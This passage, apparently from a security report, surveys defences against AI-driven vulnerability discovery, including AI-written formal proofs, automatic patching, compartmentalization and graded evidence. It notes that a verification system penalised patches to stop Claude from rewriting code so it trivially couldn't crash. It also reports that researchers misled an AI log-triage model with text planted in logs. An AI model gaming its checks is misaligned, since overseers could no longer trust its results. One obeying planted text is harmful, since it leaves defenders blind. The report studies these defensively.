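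Attack-surface reduction still requires maintainers to review a change and users to install it, but a single change can put many unknown flaws out of reach. The researcher Halvar Flake called it "the one thing that reliably works", according to *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026). The published measurements don't show that it reliably works, because they count code and settings, not attacks prevented.

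### Proving that a program cannot crash

A formal proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, while fuzzing can try only some of them. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seL4 operating system kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. The two companies took the small programs that OSS-Fuzz already uses to feed inputs to each library and compiled each one with its library into a single program that crashes on any invalid memory access. A tool then generated the statement to prove, which is roughly that this program never crashes.

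Claude wrote the proofs and a separate program, Rocq, checked them, so nobody had to trust Claude or read the proofs, which typically ran to about 600,000 lines. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and tried again. The system penalised patches to discourage Claude from rewriting a program until it trivially couldn't crash. The project produced proofs for 239 entry points and found hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing would be unlikely to reach because they need inputs of tens of megabytes.

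A proof for picparse would have to cover every width and height a file can specify. Claude couldn't complete the proof until someone added the size check.

The proofs cover only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, a design that most computers don't use. Each proof also covers only the calls that the fuzzing program makes. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library for reading data in pieces. The fuzzing program reads once and closes the file, and the proof succeeds. But the proof doesn't cover an application that reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then requests 40 more, which is a valid use of the library but returns 16 bytes from beyond the end of the file.

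For 29 libraries, Lim and colleagues have written broader test programs that allow any legitimate order of calls. Proving properties of these programs is harder, so the team has published them as challenges. They argue that the bottleneck in verification has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. In another project, described in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents wrote 22 proofs about parts of a compression library, but people approved every change to what the proofs had to show.

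A proof also doesn't cover the software around the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzer found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the verified program depended on.

### Installing patches without waiting for people

The figures for silent updates, which reached half of vulnerable machines in 27 days against 41 for manual ones, come from research published in 2009 and 2015. If machines update at a steady rate, these figures imply the following:

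| Time since the patch | Still vulnerable with silent updates | Still vulnerable with manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 84% | 89% |
| 60 days | 21% | 36% |

Updates at that speed would help against attackers who strike after two months but would do little against one who builds an exploit within a day. Browsers now ship and install updates much faster, so the old figures probably understate what automation can do.

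Without automatic updates, patching can be very slow. *RPKI* (2024) examined software that network operators use to check who is entitled to announce which internet addresses. Administrators have to install updates to this software by hand, and 41.2% of installations had at least one severe flaw that had been public for over a year.

Some patching work is hard to automate. In *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), practitioners reported patching an average of 1,200 out of 1,800 servers automatically and another 200 partly automatically, which leaves 400 to patch by hand. They found it hardest to work out each patch's prerequisites and schedule its installation, which are also the hospital's problems with its scanner.

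Automation can also shorten the time it takes for a library's fix to reach the products that use the library. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of automatically proposed security updates to their libraries, and only 3% of the updates stopped the software from building. An update that builds can still break something in use, so 3% is a minimum for the share of updates that cause problems.

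### Limiting what an attacker gains

Chrome's site isolation runs each website in a separate process, which the operating system keeps apart from the others. Before site isolation, an attacker who took over the process showing one page could sometimes read data from another site, such as the user's email. According to Lbath and colleagues, site isolation protects against 94 bugs reported from 2014 to 2018 that let one site access another's data. Reports of such bugs then fell from nine to two in six months. That drop could be partly due to chance, so the 94 bugs are the better evidence.

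This is one form of compartmentalization, dividing a system so that taking over one part doesn't give an attacker the rest. It often forces an attacker to find a second flaw, as GLM-5.3 did in its attacks on the latest Firefox versions. This protection weakens when flaws become easier to find. In a made-up example, an attacker with a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of two layers has a 4% chance of getting through both. If AI raises each chance to 80%, the chance of getting through both rises to 64%. Two layers would still be better than one, but they would no longer stop most attackers.

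Provos recommends three controls in particular:

- Staff log in with a physical key, so a stolen password is useless. Google adopted this around 2010 and has reported no successful password phishing of an employee since.
- Servers can't open connections to the internet unless somebody has approved the destination. In the attacks on the Log4j logging library in 2021, intruders generally needed the server to download their next program.
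- Machines run only approved programs, so tricking an employee into downloading a fake diagnostic tool achieves nothing.

Provos estimates that these three controls would have impeded about 65% of the incidents in a set of public breach disclosures. He advocates these controls and did the analysis himself, and impeding an attack may only slow it down. But unlike patching, the controls address stolen passwords as well as software flaws. Companies used to need several senior engineers to introduce a control like the second one, and Provos thinks one engineer with AI could now do most of the work.

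Isolation may be the only affordable protection for a machine that will never get a patch. Lbath and colleagues cite *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (O. Whitehouse, UK National Cyber Security Centre, May 2026) for the advice to isolate such systems, but they found no measurement of how well this works. For example, a hospital could let its scanner exchange images with one storage server and block all its other network traffic. An attacker could still send the scanner a malicious image through that server, but would have trouble reaching other machines or getting data out.

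Companies can also try to catch intruders early. One vendor reports that 80% of the threats its AI system flagged over 120 days were real. But in another test, AI triage missed at least 40% of the alerts from an attack. Researchers have also misled a model by planting text in the logs it was reading, and an attacker who gets into a machine can often write to its logs.

### How strong the evidence is

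Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences on who measured what, in what setting, and whether anyone confirmed the result. A strong grade requires a security benefit in large-scale use, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years, and reported by someone other than a vendor of the defence. Any other measured result on real software gets a moderate grade, unless it comes only from a vendor. Everything else gets a weak grade. One defence was graded strong, six moderate and eight weak.

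| Defence | Grade | Which limit it would relieve |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Triage and repair, by preventing new flaws |
| Removing reachable code | Moderate | Repair, by making some unknown flaws harmless |
| AI-written patches with human review | Moderate | Writing patches, though not judging them |
| Automatic updates | Moderate | Installation, on machines that can restart |
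| Compartmentalization | Moderate | Damage done before a fix exists or reaches users |
| Formal verification with AI | Weak | Discovery and repair, in the code a proof covers |
| Isolating systems that get no patches | Weak | Damage to machines that nobody can patch |

(The last column is not part of the grading.)

Established design practices score best partly because they have existed long enough for people to measure them. Android's figures cover six years, while the large set of AI-written proofs was weeks old when Lbath and colleagues finished their work, and only its makers had reported on it. A weak grade therefore means there is little evidence, not that the defence doesn't work. The grades also compare different kinds of results, such as fewer memory errors, which is a security benefit, and more accepted patches, which is only a step towards one.

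None of the studies behind the grades tested a defence against an AI attacker. Most of the established defences were in use before such attackers existed, and investigators can rarely tell whether an intruder used AI. A proper test would give the same agent the same program with and without one defence, let it adapt, and compare how often it succeeded and how much its attempts cost. Anthropic's early exploits for Firefox worked only with some protections removed, which suggests that those protections may hinder AI attackers, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of each one.

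The missing tests matter more for protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because these may lose much of their value when an agent can do the tedious work for a few dollars. They matter less for removing code, since even a very capable attacker can't exploit code that is no longer there.

### Paying for repair

Lbath and colleagues advise reward programmes and other funders to spend more on reviewing reports, writing patches and adapting them to older software versions than on finding more flaws. They describe this as a deduction they haven't tested against the records.

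In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers triage and fix incoming reports, according to the Atlantic Council. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assumed for an expert, the grants would pay for 50,000 to 125,000 hours. In November, about 4,500 flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. If each took the six hours that picparse's volunteers need, they would take about 27,000 hours in total, so the grants could cover them even at $250 an hour.

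Six hours may be far too low an estimate for a difficult flaw, and the grants also have to fund many other projects. But the calculation suggests that money is not the only shortage. PHP had few developers who knew the relevant code well enough to repair it, and a new hire could need months to learn it. Grants that pay a maintainer's salary for several years would do more to ease that shortage of developers than payments for each patch.

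Paying for each patch would also favour the kind of work that Gaynor warns against. A team that fixed 3,000 SQL injection flaws one by one would earn far more than a team that replaced the unsafe code in a fortnight.
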